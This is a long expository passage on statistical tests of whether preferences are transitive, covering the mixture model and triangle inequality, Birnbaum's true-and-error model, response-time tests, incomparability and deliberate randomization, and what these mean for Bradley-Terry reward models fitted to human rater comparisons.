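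Jim thinks about switching to the adviser of another student, Bob. Bob's adviser chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices look far more sensible, and they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. But suppose Bob's adviser also picks the nearest place. In ten typical days, B is nearer than A on one day, and C is nearer than B on one day. That leaves at least eight days when A is nearer than B and B is nearer than C, so A must be nearer than C. He should therefore choose A over C at least 80% of the time, not 70%. Regenwetter and colleagues note that this minimum holds wherever he teaches.

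The general argument is the same. In a transitive order, C can be above A only if B is above A, or C is above B, or both. The probability that C is above A is therefore at most the sum of the other two probabilities:

1 − p(A,C) ≤ [1 − p(A,B)] + [1 − p(B,C)].

Rearranging gives the triangle inequality,

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1.

The name comes from geometry, where one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together. For Bob's adviser, the left-hand side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of transitive orders can produce his choices. For Jim's adviser, it is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit. A mixture can therefore produce a cycle with equal majorities of up to two thirds.

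Breaking the inequality doesn't prove that Bob's adviser has circular preferences, because the mixture model doesn't allow for mistakes. The adviser might always prefer A to B and B to C, but choose wrongly 10% of the time on each of those pairs and 30% of the time between A and C. This would be a little odd, since A and C are the farthest apart in his order and should be the easiest to tell apart.

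Mistakes that are equally common on every pair can't cause a violation of the inequality. The raters in the earlier example, who all agreed but misclicked on one judgement in five, chose the option they preferred with probability 0.8 on each pair. Someone who never misclicks but ranks the options in reverse order 20% of the time has the same choice probabilities.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010) compare the two conditions in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*. The example of the two advisers shows that neither condition implies the other, but the mixture model is harder to satisfy. If the ten choice probabilities for five gambles were picked at random, they would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity about 12% of the time and the mixture model about 5% of the time. With up to five options, choices fit some mixture of strict orders whenever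 they satisfy every triangle inequality. Larger sets need further conditions, bringing the total number of constraints to 910 for six options and at least 488 million for eight.

### Testing the mixture model

Regenwetter and colleagues first applied the triangle inequality to 107 data sets from earlier studies, each pooling the choices of many people. The choices violated the inequality in 12 data sets, four of them significantly. Chance alone could produce about five significant results at the 5% level.

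This is weak evidence about individuals. If half the people in a study preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half had the reverse cycle, choices between each pair of options would split evenly. The left-hand side of the inequality would be 0.5, well within the limit, although nobody in the study had transitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues put little weight on the pooled data, partly because some of the studies let people go back and change their answers.

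Data from individuals are more informative. Six of Tversky's eight participants fell outside the bounds, but only one did so significantly (p = 0.01), and another was right at the threshold (p = 0.05). The participant in the table of gambles broke six of the 20 inequalities, but the violations were small enough that sampling error could explain them (p = 0.34). Tversky had picked these eight from a group of 18 because they seemed likely to produce cycles.

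Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 students whom they had not screened. The students chose among three sets of five gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, a set in which all the gambles had the same average winnings, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches or movie rentals. Each student judged every pair 20 times. Of the 54 resulting data sets, 18 fell outside the bounds, but only two did so significantly, and both came from the same student. (The paper's text puts the number inside the bounds at 23, but its table of results lists 36.)

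In three of the 54 data sets, the choices significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity but not the triangle inequality, as with Jim's adviser. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 54 tests, so these cycles may not be real. On the updated version of Tversky's gambles, the student with the two significant violations resembled Bob's adviser, with perfectly transitive majority choices but a clear violation of the triangle inequality.

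The test could have missed some students with intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose choice probabilities were drawn at random from outside the bounds, and the test detected 76.6% of them. But random probabilities usually break the bounds by a wide margin, so a person with a mild tendency to cycle could be much harder to detect, as Tversky's first participant suggests. The test also assumes that repeated choices are independent, an assumption the psychologist Michael Birnbaum disputes.

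Both conditions are less informative when choices are close to 50:50. Such choices easily form majority cycles by chance, especially when people with no preference are forced to choose. They also satisfy the triangle inequality almost automatically.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) tested 20 language models on choices between gambles. They calculated choice probabilities directly from each model's output probabilities, then raised the temperature, which makes the probabilities more even. The models satisfied the mixture conditions in an average of 28.1 out of 30 tests, up from 25.2. Song and colleagues attribute the increase to choices moving closer to 50/50 rather than to more coherent preferences.

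### Evidence for real cycles

Failing to reject the mixture model is different from showing that it is the best explanation. Ranyard and colleagues compared it with a model in which people weigh the difference in payoff against the difference in probability, and the balance shifts steadily as the gambles get farther apart. For Tversky's first participant, the best version is

p(higher payoff) = σ(2.52 − 0.98 × steps),

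where "steps" is the distance between the two gambles in the series. This gives probabilities of 0.82, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.20 for one to four steps, close to the choices in the table. It also breaks the triangle inequality: for gambles a, c and e, the left-hand side is 0.64 + 0.64 − 0.20 = 1.08.

Ranyard and colleagues compared models with Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the observed choices are under one model than under another, averaged over each model's possible settings. The first participant's choices were about ten times as probable under a model with no restrictions as under the mixture model. The earlier test had found no significant violation of the mixture model in the same data. The two results are compatible because the significance test depends only on whether some mixture comes close to the choices, while the Bayes factor also depends on the mixtures that make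 those choices unlikely, which lower the mixture model's average.

Ranyard and colleagues analyzed data for 90 people from Tversky's study and four replications. For 26 of them, the best-supported model violates both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. For another 15, it violates only weak stochastic transitivity, so a mixture of orders could still explain their choices. These shares may be too high for people in general, because two of the studies had selected 13 of the 90 for their tendency to cycle. None of the 26 came from Regenwetter and colleagues' unscreened students.

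Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for cycles using lotteries designed to encourage them, based on a paradox about which of two lotteries is likely to pay more. Suppose lottery X pays 2, 4 or 9 dollars with equal probability, Y pays 1, 6 or 8, and Z pays 3, 5 or 7. All three pay 5 dollars on average. But X pays more than Y in five of the nine possible combinations, and the same is true of Y against Z and Z against X. Someone who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference among their lotteries, even after they considered explanations based on random variation in transitive preferences.

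The mixture model is therefore a good default explanation for cycles in average choices, but it probably doesn't fit everybody. Some people seem to judge an option by how it compares with the other one on offer, and no set of fixed orders can reproduce that. Preferences can also vary a great deal without becoming circular. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* found this by applying the mixture model to the choices of people with damage to a part of the brain involved in valuing things.

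### Where the Bradley-Terry model fits in

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies all of these conditions. In this model, the odds of choosing A over C are the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. If A is favored over B and B over C, the odds of A over C are therefore at least as high as either of the other two. This property is strong stochastic transitivity, which implies the moderate and weak versions. The model also satisfies the triangle inequality because it is a mixture of orders. In the race described earlier, each option has a random finishing time, and the order of finish is a transitive ranking that changes from one occasion to the next. Regenwetter and colleagues cite a general result from 1960 that choice probabilities come from a mixture of strict orders exactly when they come from options with randomly varying values and no ties.

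However, the Bradley-Terry model allows far fewer patterns than the mixture model. The table shows what each condition requires of p(A,C) when p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both two thirds, as for Jim's adviser, and when they are both 0.9, as for Bob's.

| | Jim's adviser | Bob's adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.50 | at least 0.50 |
| Moderate or strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.67 | at least 0.90 |
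| Triangle inequality | at least 0.33 | at least 0.80 |
| Bradley-Terry model | exactly 0.80 | exactly 0.99 |
| Actual p(A,C) | 0.33 | 0.70 |

A poor Bradley-Terry fit therefore doesn't show that raters are irrational or careless. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a long answer to a medium one and a medium one to a short one, and the other 20% rank them in the opposite order. Nobody makes a mistake, and the choice probabilities satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity. But these probabilities are the same as those of the raters who misclicked, so the Bradley-Terry model fits them just as badly.

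The scores can be even more misleading for choices like those of Jim's adviser. If a developer collects equally many comparisons of all three pairs, each place wins half of its comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although she had a clear preference each time. If the developer collects only comparisons of A with B and B with C, each fitted gap is ln 2, or about 0.69, so A scores about 1.39 above C. The model then predicts that she will choose A over C 80% of the time, but she chooses C two times out of three.

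## What whole patterns of choice and response times add

The tests of transitivity described so far use only average choice proportions. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected that these averages cannot show whether anyone's preferences are transitive, because they omit which choices occurred together.

### The same proportions from opposite people

Birnbaum compares two imaginary people who each judge the same three pairs once in each of 100 blocks of trials, with other choices mixed in. The three choices in a block form either a transitive pattern or a cycle.

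| Choices within one block | Transitive? | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | Yes | 33 | 0 |
| A over B, C over B, C over A | Yes | 33 | 0 |
| B over A, B over C, C over A | Yes | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | No | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | No | 0 | 34 |
| **p(A,B)** | | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| **p(B,C)** | | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| **p(A,C)** | | 0.33 | 0.34 |

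Person 1 has the same three rankings as Jim's adviser and is transitive in every block, but Person 2 is never transitive. Their choice proportions differ by at most one choice in a hundred. Both violate weak stochastic transitivity and satisfy the triangle inequality, with left-hand sides of 1.00 and 0.98. A researcher who saw only the proportions could not tell them apart with any test. Tversky's surviving data contain only proportions, so nobody can now check whether his participants resembled Person 1 or Person 2.

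### Measuring errors with repeats

One mistake can turn a transitive pattern into a cycle, so looking at patterns isn't enough either. Birnbaum therefore uses a true-and-error model, in which a person holds fixed true preferences within a block of trials and makes independent errors in reporting them. The true preferences may be transitive or cyclic, and they may differ between people or between blocks.

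To measure the errors, the researcher shows the same pair twice in one block. The true preference is the same both times, so a reversal means that exactly one of the two reports was wrong. If the error rate is e, this happens with probability

e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

A reversal rate of 18% therefore implies an error rate of 10%. The share of people who truly prefer A, written p, doesn't appear in this formula. It comes from how often people choose A both times, which has probability

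p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

The first term covers people who prefer A and report it correctly twice, and the second covers people who prefer B and misreport it twice. The model requires e to be below one half.

Birnbaum applies this to an experiment he ran with Roman Gutierrez, in which 327 people chose between versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes 100 times larger. On one pair, 181 people chose the safer gamble both times, 75 chose the riskier one both times, and 71 switched. The 71 switches imply an error rate of about 12%, and the model estimates that 72% of people truly preferred the safer gamble. People chose it only 66% of the time because errors pull the proportions towards one half.

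Repeats like these would also help with the question about cooked rice. In World 1, where everyone prefers A but errs 30% of the time, 42% of raters would reverse their choice if asked again in the same session. In World 4, where two groups want different things, nobody would. In World 3, raters who kept either accuracy or brevity in mind for a whole session would not reverse within it, but 42% would reverse between sessions.

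These errors include misjudgements as well as slips of the finger. In Birnbaum's example, someone lifting a 100-gram and a 105-gram gold coin has about a 20% chance of judging the lighter one heavier. Birnbaum thinks the mixture model can be too strict as well as too lenient because it doesn't allow for mistakes. If people choose an obviously worse gamble 10% of the time, enough data would rule out any mixture of sensible preferences, even though errors alone would produce that 10% if the reversal rate were 18%.

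### A cycle that the averages hide

Birnbaum's main example is a made-up data set of 200 repetitions, with p(A,B) = 0.795, p(B,C) = 0.60 and p(A,C) = 0.405. The triangle inequality requires p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) to be at most 1, and here it is 0.99. By that test, a mixture of transitive orders could explain the data. The table compares the patterns with the predictions of three models.

| Chosen from A–B, B–C and A–C | Count | Independent choices | True-and-error, with a cycle | True-and-error, transitive only |
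|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | 25 | 38.7 | 24.6 | 49.3 |
| A, B, C (cycle) | 71 | 55.0 | 70.7 | 49.3 |
| A, C, A | 39 | 26.8 | 39.8 | 30.0 |
| A, C, C | 24 | 38.1 | 23.8 | 30.0 |
| B, B, A | 6 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 12.4 |
| B, B, C | 18 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 12.4 |
| B, C, A (cycle) | 11 | 7.0 | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| B, C, C | 6 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| Chi-square | | 26.71 | 0.10 | 32.9 |

Chi-square adds up the squared gaps between counts and predictions, each divided by the prediction, so a larger value means a worse fit.

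The "independent choices" column is for a model in which the person draws a new preference order for each choice, so the probability of a pattern is the product of three choice probabilities. This model fails, since its chi-square of 26.71 is far above the 1% cutoff of 13.3.

The next model assumes two true states. The person has the cyclic preference in 66% of blocks and the ranking A, C, B in the other 34%, with error rates of 21%, 18% and 20% on the three pairs. The expected number of A, B, C cycles is

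200 × (0.66 × 0.79 × 0.82 × 0.80 + 0.34 × 0.79 × 0.18 × 0.20) ≈ 70,

where the first product stands for no errors and the second for errors on B–C and A–C. The model fits almost perfectly.

The best-fitting version of the model that allows only transitive preferences has a chi-square of 32.9, above the cutoff of 6.63. It probably fits poorly because the common cycle occurs too often to be explained by errors alone. That cycle is one error away from three transitive patterns. Since errors are rarer than correct reports, these patterns should together be more common than the cycles that errors produce. But they occur 25, 24 and 18 times, or 67 in all, and the cycle occurs 71 times.

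Patterns help only because the choices within a block depend on each other. When the choices are independent, the three proportions determine how often every pattern occurs, so the patterns add no information. Birnbaum notes that one fixed cyclic preference, with error rates of 21%, 41% and 41%, gives the same predictions as the "independent choices" column. A mixture of transitive orders also gives those predictions.

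### Are successive choices independent?

Regenwetter and colleagues put other gambles between repeated choices so that each choice would be independent of the earlier ones. Birnbaum argues that this method cannot guarantee independence and that researchers should test for it.

In the experiment with 327 people, independence fits the data badly. It implies that about 143 people would choose the safer gamble twice on the pair described above, but 181 did. Across all ten pairs, its chi-square values were between 77 and 191, above the cutoff of 6.63. The true-and-error model, with the same number of fitted parameters, had values below 4.

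This is a good argument against treating pooled choices as independent draws, as Regenwetter and colleagues did when they reanalyzed older studies, but we can learn little from it about any one person. If some people like safe gambles and others like risky ones, someone's first choice predicts their second, even if each person's own choices are independent.

Birnbaum reanalyzed the choices of each of the 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, measuring how well each pair of repetitions agreed. For 15 of the 18, repetitions that were further apart agreed less, with a median correlation of −0.58 between distance and agreement. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, 15 or more negative ones would occur with probability 0.004. In another experiment, a few people followed one ranking perfectly for at least two blocks and later followed the reverse ranking just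 as perfectly. This would almost never happen if people drew a new ranking at random on every trial.

A small, steady change in attitude could explain such a switch. Birnbaum describes a person whose sensitivity to probability depends on one parameter. When the parameter is 0.7, the person ranks the five gambles in the order ABCDE. As it falls, the order changes to BCADE, then DCEBA, and finally EDCBA at 0.4. The choices look noisy over the whole experiment, although the person may have made no mistakes.

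In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), from Regenwetter's group, objected to two new statistics that Birnbaum had introduced in a follow-up paper to test independence. They argued that no one knows how often these statistics reject independence when it is true, and that the results do not replicate within the same participant. They also pointed out that Birnbaum had cited an existing test with known properties but had not used it.

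The objection makes exact significance levels doubtful, but it doesn't make independence likely, since people get tired, learn and settle into habits. The true-and-error model also makes a strong assumption, that true preferences stay fixed for a whole block. A person whose attitude drifts could change rankings partway through. Birnbaum acknowledged in 2011 that a proper test for individuals would need a larger experiment than any yet published.

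### Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries again

Butler and Pogrebna designed lotteries to encourage cycles, and each of their 100 participants made every choice twice. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) used these repeated choices to estimate how many people had truly cyclic preferences in each of 11 sets of three lotteries.

In the set with the most cycles, X pays 15, 15 or 3 pounds with equal probability, Y pays 10 pounds for certain, and Z pays 27, 5 or 5. As in the earlier example, someone who picks the lottery more likely to pay more would choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. No participant made those three choices both times, but 26 made the opposite three choices both times, which is also a cycle.

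The model estimated that 51% of participants truly had this opposite cycle, but it fit this set badly, so the estimate needs caution. The same fit put another 37% in the predicted cycle, although nobody repeated that cycle. Participants ranked the three lotteries between the two rounds, which may have changed some minds. Before the ranking task, 59 people showed the opposite cycle, and 39 did after it.

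Two other sets gave estimates of 34% and 38% for the opposite cycle, and the model fit those sets acceptably. The average over all 11 sets was 18%. It falls only to about 16% without the two sets that the model fit badly, so the finding doesn't depend on them.

Birnbaum thus confirmed that the lotteries produced cycles but rejected the rule that had inspired the lotteries. He found the opposite cycles more consistent with regret, in which people give extra weight to large differences between what they get and what they could have had. Butler (2020) accepted in his reply, *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, that the evidence for regret cycles was stronger. He wrote that he and Pogrebna had not predicted a direction because their recipe combined two influences that pull opposite ways. He called the true-and-error model a coherent alternative to tests based on proportions, but said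 that not everyone considers it uniquely suited to the job.

Birnbaum and Butler disagree more about whether cycles matter. Birnbaum had asked whether violations of transitivity are like friction in a physics laboratory, real but a distraction from the main principles. Butler replied that new insights come from the unusual cases. Someone who wants to end up with the higher payout more often than not does worse by choosing transitively among these lotteries, so Butler thinks any transitive theory of choice should specify which cases it excludes.

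### Fast choices and slow ones

Response times can also help tell noise from preference. People take longer to choose between options they value almost equally, and they make more errors on such pairs. A cycle caused by noise should therefore include at least one slow choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, looked for cycles with no slow choices.

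Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalyzed two experiments with gambles that paid a single prize. In one, by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people chose from each of ten pairs 20 times while in a brain scanner. The reanalysis first used a rough rule, counting a pair as fast if the person's average time on it was below that person's median time. By this rule, 54% of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the first data set involved only fast choices, as did 90% in the second.

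Their stricter test uses the whole distribution of response times for a pair. It counts the choices made before each possible deadline. If the person chose A at least as often as B before every deadline, and more often before some, we can infer that they prefer A.

To see why, give each occasion a strength of preference. It is positive when the person picks A and negative when they pick B, and the further it is from zero, the faster the choice. The choices made before a deadline are then those with a strength above some size s in either direction. The average strength is

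∫ [P(strength > s) − P(strength < −s)] ds,

with s running from zero to infinity. If A leads at every deadline, the bracket is never negative, so the average favors A. This holds even if the noise is lopsided.

Suppose a person gives each option a value on each occasion, and the strength of a preference is the difference between two values. The average strengths are then differences between average values, so the average preferences cannot form a cycle. If the test finds a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A, no model of this kind can explain the choices, even if the values change between occasions.

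The method can separate Jim's adviser from someone with a cyclic preference. Say the adviser gives the nearest place a value of 2, the next 1 and the farthest 0. She prefers A to B by 1 on Monday and Friday, and B to A by 2 on Wednesday. She chooses A more often, but her preference is stronger on the day she chooses B, so she should make that choice fastest. By an early deadline she has chosen B more often than A, and the test finds no preference for A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work through a version of this example with noise added.

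One of Kalenscher's participants showed a cycle in which all three preferences passed the deadline test. This person chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 on 65% of occasions, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 on 90%. But they chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 on 60% of occasions. Another participant's majority choices formed a similar cycle, but one of the three preferences failed the test, so the result was inconclusive.

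| Averages across participants | Davis-Stober and colleagues | Kalenscher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles that appeared in majority choices | 21% | 15% |
| Share of these made up only of fast choices | 54% | 90% |
| Share of these that passed the stricter test | 19% | 40% |
| Cycles as a share of all sets where the test found every preference | 19% | 14% |

The stricter test confirms far fewer cycles than the rough rule. It leaves 81% of the majority cycles unresolved in the first data set and 60% in the second, which means they could come from noise or from cyclic preferences. In the second data set, the share of cycles among fully tested sets ranged from zero to 50% from person to person.

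Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no combination of transitive preferences and noise can explain the confirmed cycles. Their proof assumes that the noise on each pair averages to zero and that a stronger preference always means a faster choice. The second assumption is well supported as a general tendency, but the proof requires it to hold exactly. Suppose Jim's adviser took the same range of times whichever place she picked. A would then lead B at every deadline because she picks it more often, and the test would classify her preferences as cyclic even though her ranking is transitive every day.

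The theorem also assumes that the choice shares and time distributions are known, but an experiment has to estimate them. In the example above, 60% means about 12 choices out of 20. Someone choosing between two options by coin toss would pick a given one 12 or more times about a quarter of the time. The cycle in the example is suggestive, but a link that weak doesn't justify saying the cycle "cannot be due to noise". The totals across 90 people are harder to dismiss, though they would be more convincing if compared with the number of cycles the test finds in simulated people whose preferences are transitive but whose choices are noisy.

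Alós-Ferrer and colleagues first circulated the paper in 2022, and the latest version is a Lancaster University working paper from May 2024. The economics database IDEAS lists three later works that cite it and, judging by their titles, none is a reply.

### How common cyclic preferences are

Birnbaum criticizes the mixture model, but he thinks cyclic preferences are rare. In the experiment with 327 people, he and Gutierrez estimated that about 1% were truly intransitive on a set of three gambles. Of the 183 most consistent participants, 141 had the same transitive ranking and 17 had its exact reverse. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum found a rate of about 3% among 220 people who judged each choice four times. The 18% for Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries is higher, as one would expect, because those lotteries were built to produce cycles.

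Even in Regenwetter and colleagues' data, Birnbaum found one possible case of intransitive preference that the choice proportions did not show. In 12 of 20 repetitions, a student chose the higher payoff in each neighboring pair in a series of four gambles, but the higher probability when choosing between the first and last. If each choice came from an independently drawn transitive order, this pattern would appear in at most 31.6% of repetitions, and the probability of seeing it 12 or more times would be at most 0.008. But Birnbaum left open whether the cycle was real, because the study's five gambles gave five different sets of four in which such a pattern could appear.

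Researchers agree less about what causes the cycles. This student's cycle ran in Tversky's direction, and the one confirmed by response times ran the other way. Birnbaum also has evidence against Tversky's proposed rule, under which people compare one attribute at a time. He cites a choice between two gambles, each with a 5% chance of its larger prize. The first paid $4.25 or $3.25, the second paid $7.25 or $1.25, and 95% of people chose the first. When the chance of the larger prize rose to 95% in both gambles, only 7% did. The two gambles always had the same probabilities, so anyone comparing one attribute at a time should have ignored the change. Birnbaum suspects that any real cycles in Tversky's experiment came from people seeing two slightly different discs as identical.

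How a choice is displayed also seems to matter. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments in which people's choices were transitive much more often when the display helped them take in each option as a whole. Simple shortcuts explained the remaining violations.

Regenwetter and colleagues showed that a cycle in someone's majority choices is poor evidence of a cyclic preference. Birnbaum showed that satisfying the triangle inequality is equally poor evidence of a transitive preference, and that researchers can use repeated choices to measure errors that choice proportions don't reveal. The response-time results make it harder to attribute every cycle to near-ties. The evidence favors transitive preferences with errors for most people, and cyclic preferences for a minority whose size depends heavily on the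 options and how people see them. All these estimates come from gambles with one or two numbers to weigh, whereas a rater comparing two paragraphs of text has many more features to compare one by one.

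## Choosing without a preference

The tests of transitivity assume that a person has a preference to report, even if it is cyclic or changes between sessions. But a forced choice also gets an answer from people with no preference, such as the raters in World 2 who tossed a coin. Indifference is only one reason choices split evenly, and equal scores don't suit every case.

Suppose a user asks for a message to a friend whose father has died. Answer A is warm and personal. Answer B is plainer but offers to bring dinner on Thursday. A rater who judges this pair many times picks each answer half the time.

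The rater may be indifferent, valuing the two responses equally, so a small improvement to either would settle the choice. Or the rater may find them incomparable because warmth and practical help both matter but neither response ranks above the other. Slightly improving a phrase in one of them wouldn't change that. A rater might also vary their choices on purpose, wanting some messages of each kind. And some raters have no opinion and click because the task requires it. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

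### The small-improvement test

Philosophers separate indifference from incomparability with a thought experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's version, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. Raz thought it need not be, so the original careers were not equally good. Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument, but Luce had already published a version for preferences in 1958, a year before his choice axiom, and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

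Some philosophers reject this conclusion and think that one career is better, or the two are equal, and we don't know which. Others think "better" is a vague word with borderline cases, like "bald". Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but holds that they can still be compared, through a fourth relation called being "on a par". The encyclopedia therefore calls such pairs incommensurable and reserves "incomparable" for pairs with no positive relation. A developer can ignore most of this dispute, but it matters whether raters don't know how the options compare, because a better-informed rater could then settle the choice.

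To run the test on raters, let A+ be answer A with one clumsy phrase repaired. The table shows how one rater would choose in each case, if the repair is obvious enough that the rater picks A+ over A 95% of the time.

| The rater | p(A+,A) | p(A,B) | p(A+,B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| is indifferent between A and B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| finds A and B incomparable | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| varies on purpose | 0.95 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |
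| has no opinion on any of them | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first row assumes that errors are equally large on every pair, but they may not be. A and A+ are nearly the same text, so a rater's impressions of them rise and fall together, and the rater can detect even a tiny difference. Suppose a rater values A and B equally, impressions of each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the difference between A+ and A varies by only 0.1. If A+ is worth 0.16 more than A, it beats A 95% of the time but beats B only about 55% of the time. It would take more than 400 judgements to distinguish that 55% from an even split. Larger improvements make the test more convincing, because an indifferent rater's choices must soon shift toward A+, while the choices of a rater who finds the answers incomparable can stay even.

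All the choices in the test must also come from one person. If half the raters always put warmth first and the other half always put practical help first, the pooled choices have the pattern in the second row, even though every rater has a firm preference. One rater whose priorities change from day to day would produce the same pattern, so it is evidence against indifference but doesn't prove incomparability.

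Tests of weak or moderate stochastic transitivity would miss the pattern because it satisfies both. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, whose left-hand side is 0.95 + 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.95, below the limit of 1. It violates only strong stochastic transitivity, which would require p(A+,B) to be at least 0.95.

### What the Bradley-Terry model does with it

Suppose a developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair from a rater in the second row. B wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the best fit puts it midway between A and A+. If a is the gap between A+ and A, the fit must also give A+ the right number of wins overall:

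σ(a) + σ(a/2) = 0.95 + 0.50.

The solution is a = 1.33.

| Pair | Actual probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| A+ over B | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| B over A | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The model understates the one real preference and adds two that the rater doesn't have. Training can then magnify these false preferences. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimized system produces A+ about 750 times as often as B, although the rater was evenly split between them.

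More data on the easy pair makes this worse. With ten times as many comparisons of A+ with A, the fitted probability of choosing A+ over A rises to 0.92, but the probability of choosing A+ over B also rises, to 0.78. If the developer compares the two versions only with B, all three answers get the same score, despite the repair in A+.

An even split justifies equal scores when raters are indifferent. The Bradley-Terry model can then fit all three pairs in the first row exactly, with A+ scoring ln 19 (about 2.94) higher than both A and B. Equal scores are also harmless for two incomparable answers considered alone, since the rater doesn't think either is worse. They cause a problem when a third answer is added, because any improvement on A must then count as an equal improvement on B.

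If raters have no opinion, equal scores fit their choices, but the answers may still differ in quality. If none of the raters in the earlier medicine example had spotted the dangerous dose, the two doses would have received the same score.

### Varying on purpose

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015), 80 students chose between lotteries in ten pairs. Each lottery paid one of four amounts with equal probability. One lottery was clearly better in six of the pairs, and the other four pairs were "hard", with no obvious winner. Each pair first appeared three times, far apart and without warning. Later, seven of the pairs appeared three times in a row, and the students were told in advance that this would happen. Only one randomly selected round counted for payment, so students had no reason to collect a mix of lotteries.

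When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer at least once. 71% did so even when the repeats came in a row and the students knew it. Nearly all the changes were on the hard pairs, and between a third and a half of the students changed their answer on each of these pairs.

Indifference doesn't explain this variation well. Two lotteries should rarely be worth exactly the same to someone, and the hard pairs weren't always the closest in value. Almost nobody varied between a sure 98 tokens and a sure 103, but many varied between a lottery paying 38, 38, 38 or 77 and one paying 16, 16, 94 or 94, whose averages differ by 7.25. In one further round for each pair, students could pay one token (5 cents) to have a computer toss a coin for them. At least once, 29% did so, though an indifferent person would have no reason to. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of the students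 who had varied their choices within a row said they had done so deliberately, typically mentioning hedging or diversification.

Agranov and Ortoleva point out that their conclusion assumes a person's tastes don't shift between two consecutive questions that the person knows are identical. If tastes can shift that quickly, the shifts could also explain the results.

Agranov and Ortoleva's later experiment, in *Ranges of Randomization*, comes close to a small-improvement test. One option stayed fixed while the other varied down a list, and on each line people could pick either option or randomize between them. Someone who randomizes only when indifferent should do so on one line at most. Most people randomized on most of the lines, over ranges that the paper calls "very large".

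The cause of this is still disputed. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment designed to separate the leading explanations. Ordinary random variation in choice explained most of the mixtures. Incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, and a taste for mixing risks each had some support but explained few of them.

A rater doesn't receive the answers as prizes, so hedging may matter less in reward modeling. However, Agranov and Ortoleva also ran short versions of their experiment with other kinds of choice, and 42% of people changed their answer when asked the same question several times in a row about dividing money between participants. If raters do vary on purpose, the proportions of their choices reflect the mix they want. A rater who deliberately picks A 70% of the time wants to see B sometimes, but a system optimized with a small β would almost never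 show it.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same policy question months apart often gave answers that looked random. Results changed greatly when later surveys offered "I don't know". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that human feedback for AI has the same problem, and that developers should check whether a judgement expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

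Their evidence comes from two datasets of scores rather than choices. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm). The researchers deliberately included many borderline prompts.

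Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

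The two PRISM percentages probably describe different sets of pairs. An appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity cutoff, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The paper does not explain why this count differs from the 683.

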